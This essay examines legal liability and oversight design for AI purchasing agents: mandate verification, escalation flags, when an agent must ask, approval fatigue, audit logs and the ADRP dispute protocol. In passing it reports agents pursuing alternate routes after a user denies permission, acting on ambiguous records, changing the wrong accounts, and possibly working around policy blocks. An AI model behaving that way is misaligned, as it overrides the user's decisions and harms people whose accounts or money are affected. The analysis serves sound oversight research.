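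The supplier should have to meet three conditions before it benefits from the presumption. It must show that the principal approved the mandate on a screen that displayed its terms, and that a verifier outside the supplier's control tested every constraint. It must also hand over the conversation, any instructions hidden from the user, and the information the agent had when it paid. AP2 largely meets the second condition because the merchant and the credential provider both run checks. Proof of approval is weaker when the supplier signs for the user, because the supplier then writes the record it relies on. The user's own signature, or a record of the approval kept by another company, would be stronger proof.

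Many current systems might not qualify. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources on how agents get permission to act. They want people to be able to trace each consequential action to a human, confirm that it was within what that human delegated, and contest it afterward. Few documented deployments reliably allow all three.

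If the supplier meets the conditions, the strength of the presumption should depend on what the verifier tested. The Miami mandate had an express price limit, so the traveler should have to prove that $780 was too much. No one tested the connection time, so the pass is only weak evidence that the traveler would accept 60 minutes. For the connection, the presumption should shift at most the burden of production. The traveler would have to point to some contrary evidence, and the supplier would then have to prove authority.

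The presumption would defeat claims supported only by an objection, which probably include many of the 140 disputes that come from regret. It would also keep people from reopening terms they had plainly set. It may not help with most hard disputes, since they are about something nobody tested.

Evidence that counts against actual authority, such as an earlier message about connections or a hidden commission, should also rebut the presumption. The itinerary and the airport's description of what arriving passengers have to do might together be enough, and so might proof of an attack on the agent. A bare denial should not be enough. The supplier could respond with its own evidence, such as proof that the approval screen showed the flight times.

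Since the supplier holds most of this evidence, it should lose the presumption if it cannot produce the records. It would then have to prove authority, though a lost log does not itself prove that the purchase was unauthorized, as Zhao's storage migration shows. The European safeguards for customers would also suit this procedure, with the supplier inviting the traveler to explain what happened but not expecting technical details that only the supplier could know.

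A second record of the conversation would protect both sides. The user's device could keep a copy, or the agent could send a hash of the conversation to the credential provider when it pays. The device's copy is safer because the hash would reveal later edits but not a message that the supplier left out before calculating it. However, an ordinary traveler may not keep the copy for long and would need a simple way to export it when a dispute begins.

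A passed check should generally create a stronger presumption of authority when the mandate is specific. If someone approved one pair of gold sneakers in a stated size from a named shop, the agent had little to interpret. A request for "cool red shoes" leaves far more to the agent's interpretation, so a passed check is much weaker evidence that the user authorized the pair it bought.

But specificity should count only if the principal supplied the detail or clearly saw it. If every extra term strengthened the supplier's position, suppliers would have reason to fill mandates with terms that users approve without reading. A tribunal should therefore compare the mandate with the original request. A user who asked for trail running shoes but signed a mandate for road shoes could use the request to rebut the presumption, even though the mandate named a single product and the shop delivered it.

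## Escalation flags that make the agent stop and ask

An escalation flag is a signal that pauses an action and sends it to the principal or a reviewer, even though the action breaks no constraint. Before buying the Miami ticket, for example, the agent could have paused and asked, "This ticket leaves 60 minutes in Miami to clear customs and recheck your bag. Do you still want it?" That question might have prevented the dispute that a presumption helps settle after the purchase.

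### Three triggers

The simplest trigger is a field the user sets in advance, such as the cart confirmation setting in the example mandate for cool red shoes in AP2's *a2a extension*. This field is easy to audit, but it treats every cart alike, so it interrupts the user for a perfect pair of shoes as well as for $1,200 boots. The user also has to choose the setting before knowing what the agent will find. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a review of 21 research proposals and five commercial agents, which found that a permission set in advance may not fit a later context.

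The second trigger is a warning sign in the situation, such as two reservations under the same name, a price several times the usual one, or only an hour to get through customs. A flag can be broader than a constraint because it leads to a question instead of a refusal. A strict 90-minute minimum for connections would block a traveler who is happy to risk a tighter one to save money, while a flag at 90 minutes would let that traveler say so.

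The third trigger is a model's doubt about whether an action serves the user's purpose. In Claude Code's version, a model reviews the agent's actions, and if it blocks three in a row or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval. A model's doubt can catch problems nobody anticipated, but its reliability depends on the model, and models often misjudge vague requests.

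### When the law requires an agent to ask

American agency law has long required human agents to ask in some situations. Section 44 of the Restatement (Second) of Agency, published in 1958, lets an agent act on a reasonable reading of an ambiguous instruction if the agent has no notice of the facts that make it ambiguous. Under comment c, an agent who "should realize the possibility of conflicting interpretations" ordinarily has no authority to act and has a duty to get clearer instructions from the principal.

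The Supreme Court of Missouri's *R. Rowland & Co. v. Leahy* (1978) applied this comment to a stockbroker. In July 1972 David Leahy told the broker to buy 1,000 shares of Occidental Petroleum when the market opened the next morning. Trading in the stock had stopped at the time. The broker ordered the shares before trading resumed, so they were bought at $18.25, the price set for all the waiting orders. Leahy had wanted the broker to wait and buy at the market price, which was $16 when he heard about the purchase. He refused to pay, and the brokerage sold the shares for $13.25 and sued him. The court held that the broker should have realized the instruction could be read either way. The broker took the risk by acting without asking, so the brokerage bore the loss.

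Later events can also make an instruction ambiguous. In *Gardenhire v. Phoenix Title and Trust Co* (Arizona Court of Appeals, 1970), William Gardenhire had told an escrow company to send his share of the $200 monthly payments on a property to his former wife as child support. This worked well enough until the buyers paid off the remaining $9,749.31 all at once. The company sent her his share without asking him, and the court held that it had a duty to contact him first. Similarly, the condition "one stop" becomes ambiguous if the stop turns out to last an hour and include customs.

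These rulings limit the rule, which the Supreme Court of Colorado (1935) also stated, that the principal bears the risk of an agent's reasonable misreading. The principal still bears that risk when the agent could not have noticed the ambiguity, but it shifts to the agent if the agent should have noticed.

Comment c could decide the Miami case, which is otherwise close, because that closeness helps the traveler. If the agent should have seen that the request could reasonably be read either way, it had to ask, whichever reading the tribunal would have chosen. But nearly every instruction has a second possible reading, so "ordinarily" must be read to allow exceptions for doubts too small to mention. The Third Restatement has also replaced the Second, though DeMott, who led the drafting of the Third, agrees that agents must sometimes ask.

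English courts apply a similar rule to banks, which act as their customers' agents when they make payments. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023), the UK Supreme Court explained that a bank must promptly carry out a clear and valid instruction and need not consider whether the payment is wise. But if an instruction is obviously ambiguous, the bank may have to ask what the customer means. Quoting a 1983 judgment, the court added that this is especially so given "the facilities of modern communications," if time permits. Guessing is even harder to justify for an AI agent that can message the traveler's phone.

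*Philipp* also restated the Quincecare duty, named after a case about a company chairman who stole money the company had borrowed. If a bank has reasonable grounds to believe that someone giving payment orders for a customer is trying to defraud the customer, it must check with the customer before paying. The court based this duty on authority. No principal authorizes an agent to defraud them, so the agent has no actual authority, and the bank can't rely on apparent authority once a reasonable banker would have made inquiries. If the bank pays without checking and the order turns out to be unauthorized, it can't charge the customer's account. The customer doesn't have to prove that an inquiry would have exposed the fraud.

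The court refused to extend the duty to a customer whom fraudsters had tricked into ordering a payment herself, because no dishonest agent had given the order on her behalf. Earlier judges had accepted that unease alone does not justify delaying a payment, and that a bank need not act as an "amateur detective." A hijacked AI agent resembles the dishonest chairman, at least from the bank's point of view, but a bank that sees $780 going to an airline has no reason to inquire. If anyone had a duty to ask about the hour in Miami, it was the company whose software had read the itinerary.

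### The "look or ask" standard

Comment c depends on what an agent "should realize," which is hard to apply to software. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, propose a test based on what the agent has seen. They start from what linguists call presuppositions, the claims that a request takes for granted. "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva," for example, presupposes that exactly one reservation fits. Under their standard, an agent may act only if every such claim is in one of three states:

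- **Settled.** What the agent has seen shows that the claim is true. For example, a search that lists every match returns one reservation.
- **Resolved.** The agent raised the doubt with the user, who then answered the question or explicitly authorized the action despite the doubt.
- **Disclosed.** The agent told the user about the doubt while the user could still undo the action.

In short, the agent should look if a search can settle the claim, and ask if no search can.

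The researchers also prove a limit for any agent. Let *a*₁ be the probability that the agent acts before asking anything when one reservation matches, and *a*₂ the same probability when two match. If every search the agent may run returns results with the same probabilities in both cases, then *a*₁ = *a*₂, because the agent chooses each step from what it has seen so far. An extra instruction or a second reviewer doesn't help if it adds no new results, because it lowers both probabilities by the same amount. The limit would apply to the Miami ticket if the flight search returned the price and the airports but not the times.

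### How agents behaved when a second record existed

To test this, the researchers wrote 16 short tasks like the Silva cancellation, each with an action the agent could not undo. They varied what the search returned and ran each agent 80 times per version. They tested 36 earlier agents and three newer models. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent acted without asking.

| What the search returned | Earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
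|---|---|---|---|---|
| One match, and only one exists | 80% | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| First of two matches, with no sign of the other | 79% | 100% | 93% | 96% |
| First of two, in a tool described as returning only the first | 84% | 38% | 81% | 68% |
| First of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3% | 14% | 9% |
| First of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

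Telling the earlier agents about a second reservation stopped them much less often than showing it to them. When given a count of matching reservations, 23 of the 36 agents acted in more than half of their runs, but only six did so when the search listed both reservations. Most gave the right number when the researchers separately asked how many reservations matched. The agents could have found the second reservation with a single search. They acted in 8% of the runs where they opened it and 74% of the runs where they didn't. Part of this difference may reflect how careful the agents already were, since they chose whether to look.

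When the search results included a second reservation in their count, the newer models always opened it and never canceled. But they almost always canceled when nothing hinted at a second reservation, as expected from the proof. When a note said that other reservations might match, they asked the user in most runs, even if there was only one reservation. The standard requires them to ask because the note leaves open whether another reservation matches, but a user with only one would find the question pointless.

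A user's false claim can make an agent more or less likely to stop. In another set of tasks, a user asked the agent to delete a folder and said that it was empty, although its record showed one item. The 27 earlier agents that reliably acted when the claim was true deleted the folder or otherwise acted 28% of the time on average, compared with 67% when the user had not made the claim. In these tasks, a count worked as well as a list. But when the user added "There is only one" to requests like the Silva cancellation, the rate at which 18 reliable agents acted after a count of two rose from 65% to 78%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these agents checked a claim about the record they were about to change but trusted the user about any other record.

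The researchers then added a line to the agent's standing instructions, telling it to act only within what the user's words authorize and to ask if a description fits more than one record. This cut how often the earlier agents acted after a count from 54% to 9%. The line worked as intended for seven of the 36, which still acted when only one record matched. Another 16 now rarely acted even with a single match, though a few of them had already been hesitant. When the search showed only the first match, the line could not make any agent much more careful with two records than with one.

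A more realistic test used tau-bench, a standard benchmark in which agents serve simulated retail customers. Its customer search returns the first person who matches a name and zip code. The researchers added a second customer with the same name and zip code and ran 13 earlier agents on 87 tasks. The results below are for customers who knew their street address and would give it if asked.

| Customer search | Changes to the wrong account | Other customer's data revealed | Task completed |
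|---|---|---|---|
| Only one customer exists | None possible | None possible | 66% |
| Returns the first match, which is the other customer | 26% | 92% | 12% |
| Returns every match | 4% | 30% | 55% |
| Returns every match with part of the street hidden | 1% | 8% | 65% |
| Returns an account only if the street matches | 0% | 0% | 67% |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did little better with the original search, changing the wrong account in 11 and 7 of 40 conversations, respectively. When the search returned every match, neither model changed the wrong account, but together they completed only 11 of the 80 tasks. They usually asked for an email address, which the simulated customers in that test did not have.

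With part of the street hidden, the agent named the other customer's street while asking which account was right in nearly two-thirds of the conversations where this was possible. The table's third column leaves out this drawback. The street check avoided it by making the customer supply the address. The check's zeros follow from its design, so the useful finding is that it did not reduce the number of completed tasks. It would not stop an impostor who knew the address.

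Real tools can hide the signal too. Zhao and colleagues surveyed 418 search tools and found that about 40% of the deployed ones that limit their results give no sign that more exist. In most of these, the underlying service reported that there were more results, but the connecting software dropped that information. Nearly all would still show at least ten results, so two customers with the same name would usually both appear.

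### When a question is worth asking

The look-or-ask standard applies however unlikely a second match is. That is sensible before canceling what may be a stranger's flight, but an agent that followed it for every detail of a purchase would never stop asking. A rule for ordinary errands has to weigh the question against the interruption:

Ask if *p* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the user would object, *L* is the loss that asking would prevent if the user would object, and *c* is the loss caused by asking, including the user's time and the risk that the fare rises while the agent waits.

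Suppose the agent can buy the $780 ticket with a 60-minute connection in Miami or an $860 ticket with a three-hour one. A traveler who would object to the short connection is $200 worse off with the cheaper ticket, because they risk paying for a hotel and another flight. A traveler who wouldn't object is $80 worse off with the more expensive ticket. If there is a 20% chance that the traveler would object, buying the cheaper ticket without asking has an expected loss of $40. Asking costs $5, so the agent should ask.

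The agent could also choose the $860 ticket without asking. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule that takes this option into account. The value of a question is the expected result of the agent's best choice after hearing the answer, minus the expected result of its best choice now. In this example, that equals the smaller of the two expected losses.

| Chance of objection | Expected loss with the $780 ticket | Expected loss with the $860 ticket | Value of asking | Best course |
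|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2 | $79.20 | $2 | Buy the $780 ticket |
| 20% | $40 | $64 | $40 | Ask |
| 50% | $100 | $40 | $40 | Ask |
| 97% | $194 | $2.40 | $2.40 | Buy the $860 ticket |

The agent should ask if the chance of objection is between 2.5% and about 94%. Above that range, it can buy the safer ticket without asking, since that ticket is still under the traveler's $900 limit. A free cancellation period would narrow the range by reducing the $200 loss. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a question has no informational value if the answer would not change what the agent believes, what it may do, or which action is best.

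Dong and colleagues had language models estimate the probabilities and imagine the user's likely answers. In one test, the agent saw five of a user's past flight choices and had to predict which of three new flights the user would prefer. Across this and three other kinds of task, their rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. However, the researchers set the penalty for each question themselves, and a model that underestimates how common objections are will fail to ask when it should.

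The timing of the question also matters. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming an agent's work at intermediate points cut task completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. For example, a traveler would rather hear about a short connection before the agent books a hotel and a car around it.

### Approval by habit

All of this assumes that the user reads the question. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. The 97% approval rate alone is weak evidence that users aren't reading the prompts, since most prompts probably concern safe commands. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is better evidence, because they refused about 17% of dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

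Other studies find the same habit. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants reported reading permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of them, the agent's actions were approved automatically, sometimes because users had turned off prompts to avoid hundreds per session. In another 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

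Inattention changes the calculation for the Miami ticket. If *r* is the chance that the traveler reads the question and answers it properly, the agent should ask only if *r* × *p* × *L* > *c*. With a 20% chance of objection, the question is worth $40 if the traveler always answers properly. At the testers' early rate of 17%, it is worth $6.80, which is more than the $5 cost, but at their later rate of 5% it is worth only $2. These figures only illustrate the effect, since a traveler may be more attentive than the testers were. Each unnecessary question also makes the next one less likely to get a proper answer, and the cost of asking should include this effect.

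Better wording can recover some of the lost attention. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's proposed actions. In one scenario, the user had said to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asked to send the auditor a file with an ordinary name, which it had built several steps earlier from the raw invoices. Each group saw a different kind of prompt:

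| What the prompt showed | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

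Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the study was small and its results are also consistent with no gain. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful actions. For the Miami ticket, the agent should remind the traveler of the suitcase and say what the hour has to cover, instead of asking, "Approve purchase of $780?"

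### What a flag should do to liability

Suppose the agent flags the Miami connection and then buys the ticket before the traveler answers. The supplier can no longer argue that the agent had no reason to notice the problem, because the flag is in the supplier's own records. Under comment c, the agent ordinarily lacked authority to continue. The supplier should lose any presumption in its favor on the connection, and, by analogy with *Philipp*, the traveler shouldn't have to prove that they would have said no. The same should apply if the traveler refuses and the agent then buys a ticket with 65 minutes in Miami. This could easily happen, because *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that agents are designed to look for another way to proceed after a user denies permission.

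If the traveler ignores the flag, the agent should wait, unless the traveler had agreed that silence would count as permission. If the fare expires in the meantime, the traveler should bear the loss.

Approvals are harder to judge when the traveler didn't read the flag. The agent can't detect inattention, so it takes a tap on "yes" to mean that the traveler wants the ticket. The approval should count, but only for what the flag made clear. A traveler who approved "60 minutes to clear customs and recheck your bag" has accepted the risk of a short connection, while one who approved "$780, one stop" has not.

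A tribunal should also check whether the reply to a flag resolved the agent's doubt. In the retail benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol made 14 changes to the wrong account after questioning which account was right. In ten cases, the customer's reply did not distinguish between the two accounts. In the other four, the customer told the agent to continue with an account the agent had called verified. A log would show a flag and a reply in every case, but no reply identified the right account or knowingly authorized the agent to proceed despite the doubt.

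Past approvals deserve similar caution. They can be evidence of implied authority, but *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working instead of growing trust. The supplier will usually have records of how many prompts the user had already seen that day and how quickly the user answered, and it should have to produce them if it relies on the approval.

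If the agent never raised a flag, liability should depend on why. The itinerary for the Miami ticket showed the 60 minutes, and the airport publishes what arriving passengers have to do, so the supplier would struggle to argue that its agent had no notice. If a search tool had hidden the times, no agent could have known to ask about them, and whoever built or chose that tool would be at fault. If nothing available at the time suggested a problem, the agent acted on a reasonable reading and the traveler should bear the loss.

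### If suppliers flag everything

One objection is that suppliers will flag every purchase, because each approval would move some blame to the user. Users would then soon stop reading the flags. Banking law discourages similar overcaution by making banks liable for wrongly refusing to pay. *Philipp* cites a New Zealand case in which a bank refused a customer's order because it reasonably believed that paying would assist a breach of trust. That belief was no defense, because the bank could not show actual wrongdoing. A supplier could likewise owe compensation when a needless question makes the traveler miss a good fare, but few people would sue over $80, and many would never learn that they had lost it.

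Suppliers also risk annoying their customers with constant prompts, but this may not restrain them much. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A supplier could keep prompting users until they chose such a setting, then cite it as proof of broad authority. A tribunal should therefore give little weight to a blanket permission granted after many trivial questions. Narrower permissions would help both sides. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system in which "Always Allow" applied only within a stated boundary, and users granted these limited permissions 3.5 times as often as users of the ordinary prompts did.

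The best answer is to make indiscriminate flags useless as a defense. An approval should protect the supplier only if the flag named the particular problem, the user could answer it, and a different answer would have changed the purchase. Suppliers could also report how often each kind of flag leads users to change or refuse an action. If users almost never do, either the flag concerns something that doesn't matter or nobody is reading it, and either way the approvals are weak evidence of what users wanted. A supplier could still write a specific warning for every possible defect in a ticket, and a tribunal would then have to decide whether an ordinary traveler could have found the warning about the hour in Miami among the others.

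## Reversing a verified action after a ruling

An agent that rarely asks will sometimes buy things its principal doesn't want. Some systems accept this and let an action through, record it, and reverse or compensate for it if a later review finds the agent lacked authority. For the Miami ticket, the agent would buy without asking, and the traveler would get the $780 back if a tribunal ruled the purchase unauthorized. This works only if the reviewer can tell who acted, the records are reliable, and someone can still undo the effects.

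### Optimistic security

The idea is older than AI agents. Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, imagines an employee who needs to print a proposal before a deadline and finds that someone has changed the printer's configuration file. Only the system administrator may edit that file, and the administrator is unavailable. Povey calls the repair a "questionable" action, because it may be legitimate but needs privileges the employee doesn't normally have. An "optimistic" system would allow it, log it, and let the administrator decide later whether to reverse it. It would still block actions that the rules class as dangerous.

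A questionable action qualifies only if it has a compensating transaction, a second operation that returns the data to a valid state. The system must also authenticate each user and write enough to an append-only log for someone to reconstruct and reverse the action.

Povey thought this approach suited urgent, collaborative work such as health care, but not accounting or finance, where the risk of fraud outweighed the benefits. The same concern applies to purchases. But Povey also expected systems to combine strict and optimistic rules, and an agent's mandate can do this by using a constraint to block the $1,400 ticket and leaving the hour in Miami to a later review.

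Etalle and Winsborough (2007), in *A posteriori compliance control*, deter violations by giving data only to users who work on auditable computers and who face a penalty if an audit finds a violation. They present this as a supplement to preventive checks. Cederquist, Corin and colleagues, in *An Audit Logic for Accountability (Extended Version)*, always grant access and let an auditor ask for a justification afterward. If Alice told Bob that he could read a file, Bob may rely on that, and the auditor then asks Alice what entitled her to say it. By the same logic, an airline could rely on a signed mandate, and the agent's supplier would have to justify drafting it.

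Dekker sets two conditions for such audits in *Flexible Access Control for Dynamic Collaborative Environments*. Nobody can forge or bypass the log, and users cannot disappear before accounting for what they did. Hospitals can meet these conditions, and the planners of the Dutch national health record system similarly let doctors open records that they might later have to justify opening. Dekker thought the conditions were unrealistic for an online store with thousands of customers on different continents. Shopping agents operate in roughly that setting, and any penalties would also have to fall on the companies that supply them.

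### What the records must contain

Many agents don't yet keep good enough records. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that an auditor must establish what happened, in what context, whether it followed the rules, who was responsible, and whether anyone has altered the evidence. The paper proves that if a log omits a field that a rule depends on, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent followed that rule, however many events the log contains.

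In one example, a log shows that an agent sent an email but omits that a policy check blocked the first version and a person approved a modified one. Without those entries, an auditor can't tell whether the agent behaved properly or found a way around the block. Of the existing approaches surveyed, only two protected records against tampering. Checking each action and recording it securely added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, so speed is not the obstacle.

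Even with a complete log, an auditor can more easily show that a purchase was improper than that it was proper. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011) considers rules that allow an action only for a stated purpose. An auditor can prove a violation if nobody pursuing that purpose would have acted that way, but proving compliance is practically impossible because the same actions might also have served another purpose. If an agent buys a good ticket that also earns the agent's supplier a commission, the log is consistent with the agent having acted for the user's benefit or for the commission.

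### The Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol

*ADRP*, the Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol, applies later reversal to agents' transactions. B. Stone of the company SwarmSync.AI submitted the current version in September 2026 as an Internet-Draft, a working document that an individual can send to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The IETF has not endorsed it. It covers only transactions between US businesses, so suppose that the traveler's employer is buying the Miami ticket and that both the employer and the airline have adopted the protocol. A dispute would go as follows:

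1. Before the agent starts work, the employer signs an arbitration mandate, an optional companion to the AP2 mandates. It names a pool of arbitrators and a schedule of fees.
2. The agent buys the ticket. Software records its actions in a signed chain of hashes, which serves as proof of what it did. The $780 goes into escrow, where a third party holds it.
3. If the agent notices a problem, it may send the employer a flag. The flag is only advice, and it expires after 72 hours unless the employer acts on it.
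4. The employer, or a delegate such as its compliance team, may file a formal dispute within 72 hours and pay a fee. The agent can't file one.
5. A panel of AI arbitrators has four hours to rule. It can release the money to the airline, refund it, or split it.
6. Either side may appeal once.

For transactions above $1,000, the panel is human and has 24 hours, and the 72-hour limits become 14 days. The lowest of the protocol's three tiers allows no disputes.

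Reserving the formal filing for the principal follows agency law, in which the agent is not a party to the transaction. It also prevents a malfunctioning agent from running up fees. But a flag does nothing if the employer doesn't read it in time.

Code settles disputes about problems such as a broken signature, a revoked permission or a purchase outside the mandate's limits, while arbitrators settle disputes about meaning. The second group includes "fitness for purpose" disputes, where a result is formally compliant but doesn't suit the principal's purpose. The Miami ticket fits this category well. However, another provision automatically resolves a dispute when every check attached to the order has passed, which would end the Miami dispute before an arbitrator saw it. The draft does not explain which rule prevails. The employer could avoid the problem by listing human review among the order's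 checks, but only if it did so before the purchase.

The best idea in the draft is that a ruling refers to the proof without changing it. The ruling contains the proof's hash and an instruction about the money, and the payment software follows the latest valid ruling. Anyone who reads the records later can still see that the agent paid $780 for this ticket and that every constraint passed, along with the ruling that the employer gets a refund.

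### The wrong Portland

In Stone's worked example, a small business's agent books a $250 hotel room in Portland, Maine. The business wanted Portland, Oregon, but its mandate said only "Portland," and the order had no checks attached. The agent flags the booking, and the business files a dispute and pays a $25 fee. The arbitrators find that the agent's choice was reasonable but that the business meant Oregon. They return $175 to the business and give the hotel $75. The business also loses half its fee, so it recovers $162.50 after costs.

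Under agency law, the business would probably pay the full price rather than part of it, unless the agent should have noticed that there are two Portlands and asked which one the business meant. Seventy percent may be a sensible compromise when nobody can tell whether the agent should have noticed, but the arbitrators in the example had decided that the agent's choice was reasonable.

The hotel also pays for the agent's mistake, even though it accurately described the room it offered in Maine. The company that supplied the agent pays nothing, because escrow can move money only between the buyer and the seller.

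### Silence as approval

If the employer does nothing for 72 hours, *ADRP* releases the payment. Sellers need a rule like this because a buyer who forgot to respond could otherwise tie up their money indefinitely. The rule works well when the buyer can spot the defect at once, such as a missing chapter in a document.

Escrow works badly for travel purchases of this size because it lasts only seven days. An employee may not look closely at an itinerary until the week of the trip, and a guest may learn only at the airport that the ticket is to the wrong Portland. A longer window would help. The buyers who most need protection are also the least likely to respond, because they gave the task to an agent to avoid thinking about it.

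The draft equates silence with approval in its principles, but with release of the money in its technical format. The second version is easier to defend. Releasing the money after three days gives the airline certainty, but the employer's silence is poor evidence that it wanted the ticket. If the employer later brings a claim against the agent's supplier, a tribunal should not count that silence as consent.

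### A filing fee of 10%

The fee for filing a dispute is 10% of the transaction's value, with a minimum of $1, or $50 in the highest tier. Filers get it back if they win, forfeit half if they lose but presented new evidence, and forfeit all of it if the arbitrators consider the dispute frivolous. A buyer who cares only about the money should file if the chance of winning is greater than fee ÷ (fee + amount at stake), assuming a loss forfeits the whole fee.

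| Dispute | Fee | Amount at stake | Chance of winning needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full refund of the $780 ticket | $78 | $780 | 9% |
| $80 back on the $780 ticket | $78 | $80 | 49% |
| Full refund of a $100 purchase in the highest tier | $50 | $100 | 33% |

The fee hardly discourages a buyer who regrets a purchase and wants a full refund. If such claims succeed one time in ten, a buyer who files one over the $780 ticket still gains about $8 on average. But the fee is a serious obstacle to a modest claim, such as a complaint that the agent overpaid by $80, because it depends on the purchase price. Charging 10% of the amount claimed instead would fix this.

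Stone recognizes that a rich company could afford to file disputes just to harass a competitor. The draft therefore suggests limiting each principal's disputes to 0.5% of its transactions over the previous 30 days. Read literally, this limit allows one dispute for every 200 transactions, so a small business that made 20 purchases in a month couldn't file any.

### When the arbitrator is late

The April version of *ADRP* required refunding the buyer if the arbitrators missed their deadline. This gave a dishonest buyer a reason to overload the arbitrators with traffic until the deadline passed. In September, Stone changed the text so that a missed deadline no longer decides the case. The arbitration mandate must now state what happens after a missed deadline, and the recommended choice is to keep the money in escrow and appoint a new panel.

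But the September version's table of deadlines and fees still lists "refund-to-buyer" as the default. This looks like a leftover, but it could lead programs written from the draft to handle the same case differently. For the Miami ticket, a program that follows the table would return the $780 to the employer after four hours, while another would hold it for a second panel.

Nobody has yet shown that the protocol works at scale. Stone wants a 90-day trial first, partly to learn whether principals will write useful checks into their orders. SwarmSync would initially choose the arbitrators, so businesses would have to trust the company as well as its software.

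### Attaching the remedy to the permission

Escrow can return money but can't cancel a hotel room or withdraw an application. Software engineers have long handled such cases with a pattern called Sagas, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem published in 1987. It divides a long process into steps and pairs each step with a compensating action that runs if a later step fails. If an agent reserves a flight and then can't find a hotel, for example, it cancels the flight.

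Existing systems keep these compensating actions in the agent's plan. Bhatia and Neuman point out that when the agent hands part of a task to another company's agent, it passes on only the permission, as a signed token, and not the plan. They therefore propose issuing the token with the compensating actions written into it, so that whoever can incur a cost also has instructions for reversing it. For example, a token for reserving a flight could include how to cancel the reservation and where to send the refund.

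Common token formats have no place for this. Many companies also check tokens offline, which makes it hard to tell every agent in a chain that a task has failed. Rewinding the agent and letting it try again is unsafe because a language model may word its second request slightly differently, and a shop might then treat it as a new order.

A remedy written into a token also can't create a right to a refund. If the airline sells a nonrefundable ticket, an instruction to refund it has no effect unless the airline has agreed to honor such instructions. A hijacked agent could also misuse a power to cancel by canceling a ticket the traveler wanted. Povey considered a related problem and left designers to decide whether an administrator should be able to undo a reversal.

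The agent paid a holding deposit to take an apartment off the market before the background checks. When the security monitor later stopped the process because the letting agency demanded extra data, no compensating action could return the deposit. Bhatia and Neuman think that in such cases the system should, before stopping, tell the user what it has completed, what it can undo and what the user will lose, and let the user choose between sharing the data and losing the money. They admit that they don't know what should happen if the user is asleep.

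### Does cheap reversal make agents careless?

Bhatia and Neuman also worry that good recovery will weaken the checks that come before it. If undoing a purchase costs almost nothing, a developer may let the agent guess more often instead of annoying users with questions. Economists call this moral hazard, because the developer gets a smoother product while other people pay for the failed purchases. Nobody has measured the effect in AI agents, and researchers still debate whether seat belts and better brakes have a similar effect on drivers.

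Asking the user fewer questions can sometimes be reasonable when an action is easy to reverse. Suppose free cancellation cuts the harm from an unwanted Miami ticket from $200 to $10. With a 20% chance of objection, the expected loss falls from $40 to $2, so a question that costs $5 is no longer worthwhile. This calculation fails if the supplier uses the $10 figure but the traveler doesn't notice the short connection until the cancellation period is over.

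As a remedy, they propose that every reversal leave a permanent mark on the agent's reputation, as airlines record near misses even when nobody was hurt. This would encourage developers to prevent mistakes, but also to make reversals hard to get. A smaller penalty for mistakes that the supplier finds and corrects itself would reduce that temptation.

### From refundable tickets to disclosed secrets

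How safely an agent can act first depends on what a reversal would restore.

| Action | What a reversal can restore | What it can't restore |
|---|---|---|
| Booking a ticket with free cancellation | The full fare | A better fare that has since sold out |
| Deleting a file after saving a copy | The file | Time that people lost while it was missing |
| Buying a nonrefundable ticket with the money in escrow | The money, if the ruling favors the buyer | The airline's chance to sell the seat, if the ruling comes too late |
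| Loosening the permissions on a password file | The old permissions | Whatever someone did while the file was open to them |
| Paying a holding deposit | Nothing, unless the recipient agrees | The deposit |
| Disclosing a secret | Nothing | The secrecy |

An action's place in this order can change. A refundable ticket becomes nonrefundable after its refund deadline, and a deleted file is recoverable only if someone kept a copy. Povey's prototype could save deleted files, but he advised against using that feature routinely because large deletions would fill the disk. An agent should therefore confirm that an action can be reversed before relying on that, for example by checking that last night's backup finished.

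An administrator can restore the password file's old permissions in a second, but can't be sure what anyone did in the meantime. Reversing a large trade may not undo its effects either, since competitors may already have reacted to the price.

For the Miami ticket, the agent can reasonably rely on reversal instead of asking first if the traveler sees the itinerary while cancellation is free. After the trip, a ruling can get the traveler's $780 back, but it can't undo a missed wedding. An agent with information about the wedding should ask before buying, no matter how generous the refund policy is.

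In a task with several steps, the agent should ask the user before taking the first step that nobody can undo. For the apartment, that step was paying the deposit. The agent could have shown the user the agency's list of required documents before paying, although this wouldn't have helped if the agency's agent changed its demands afterward.

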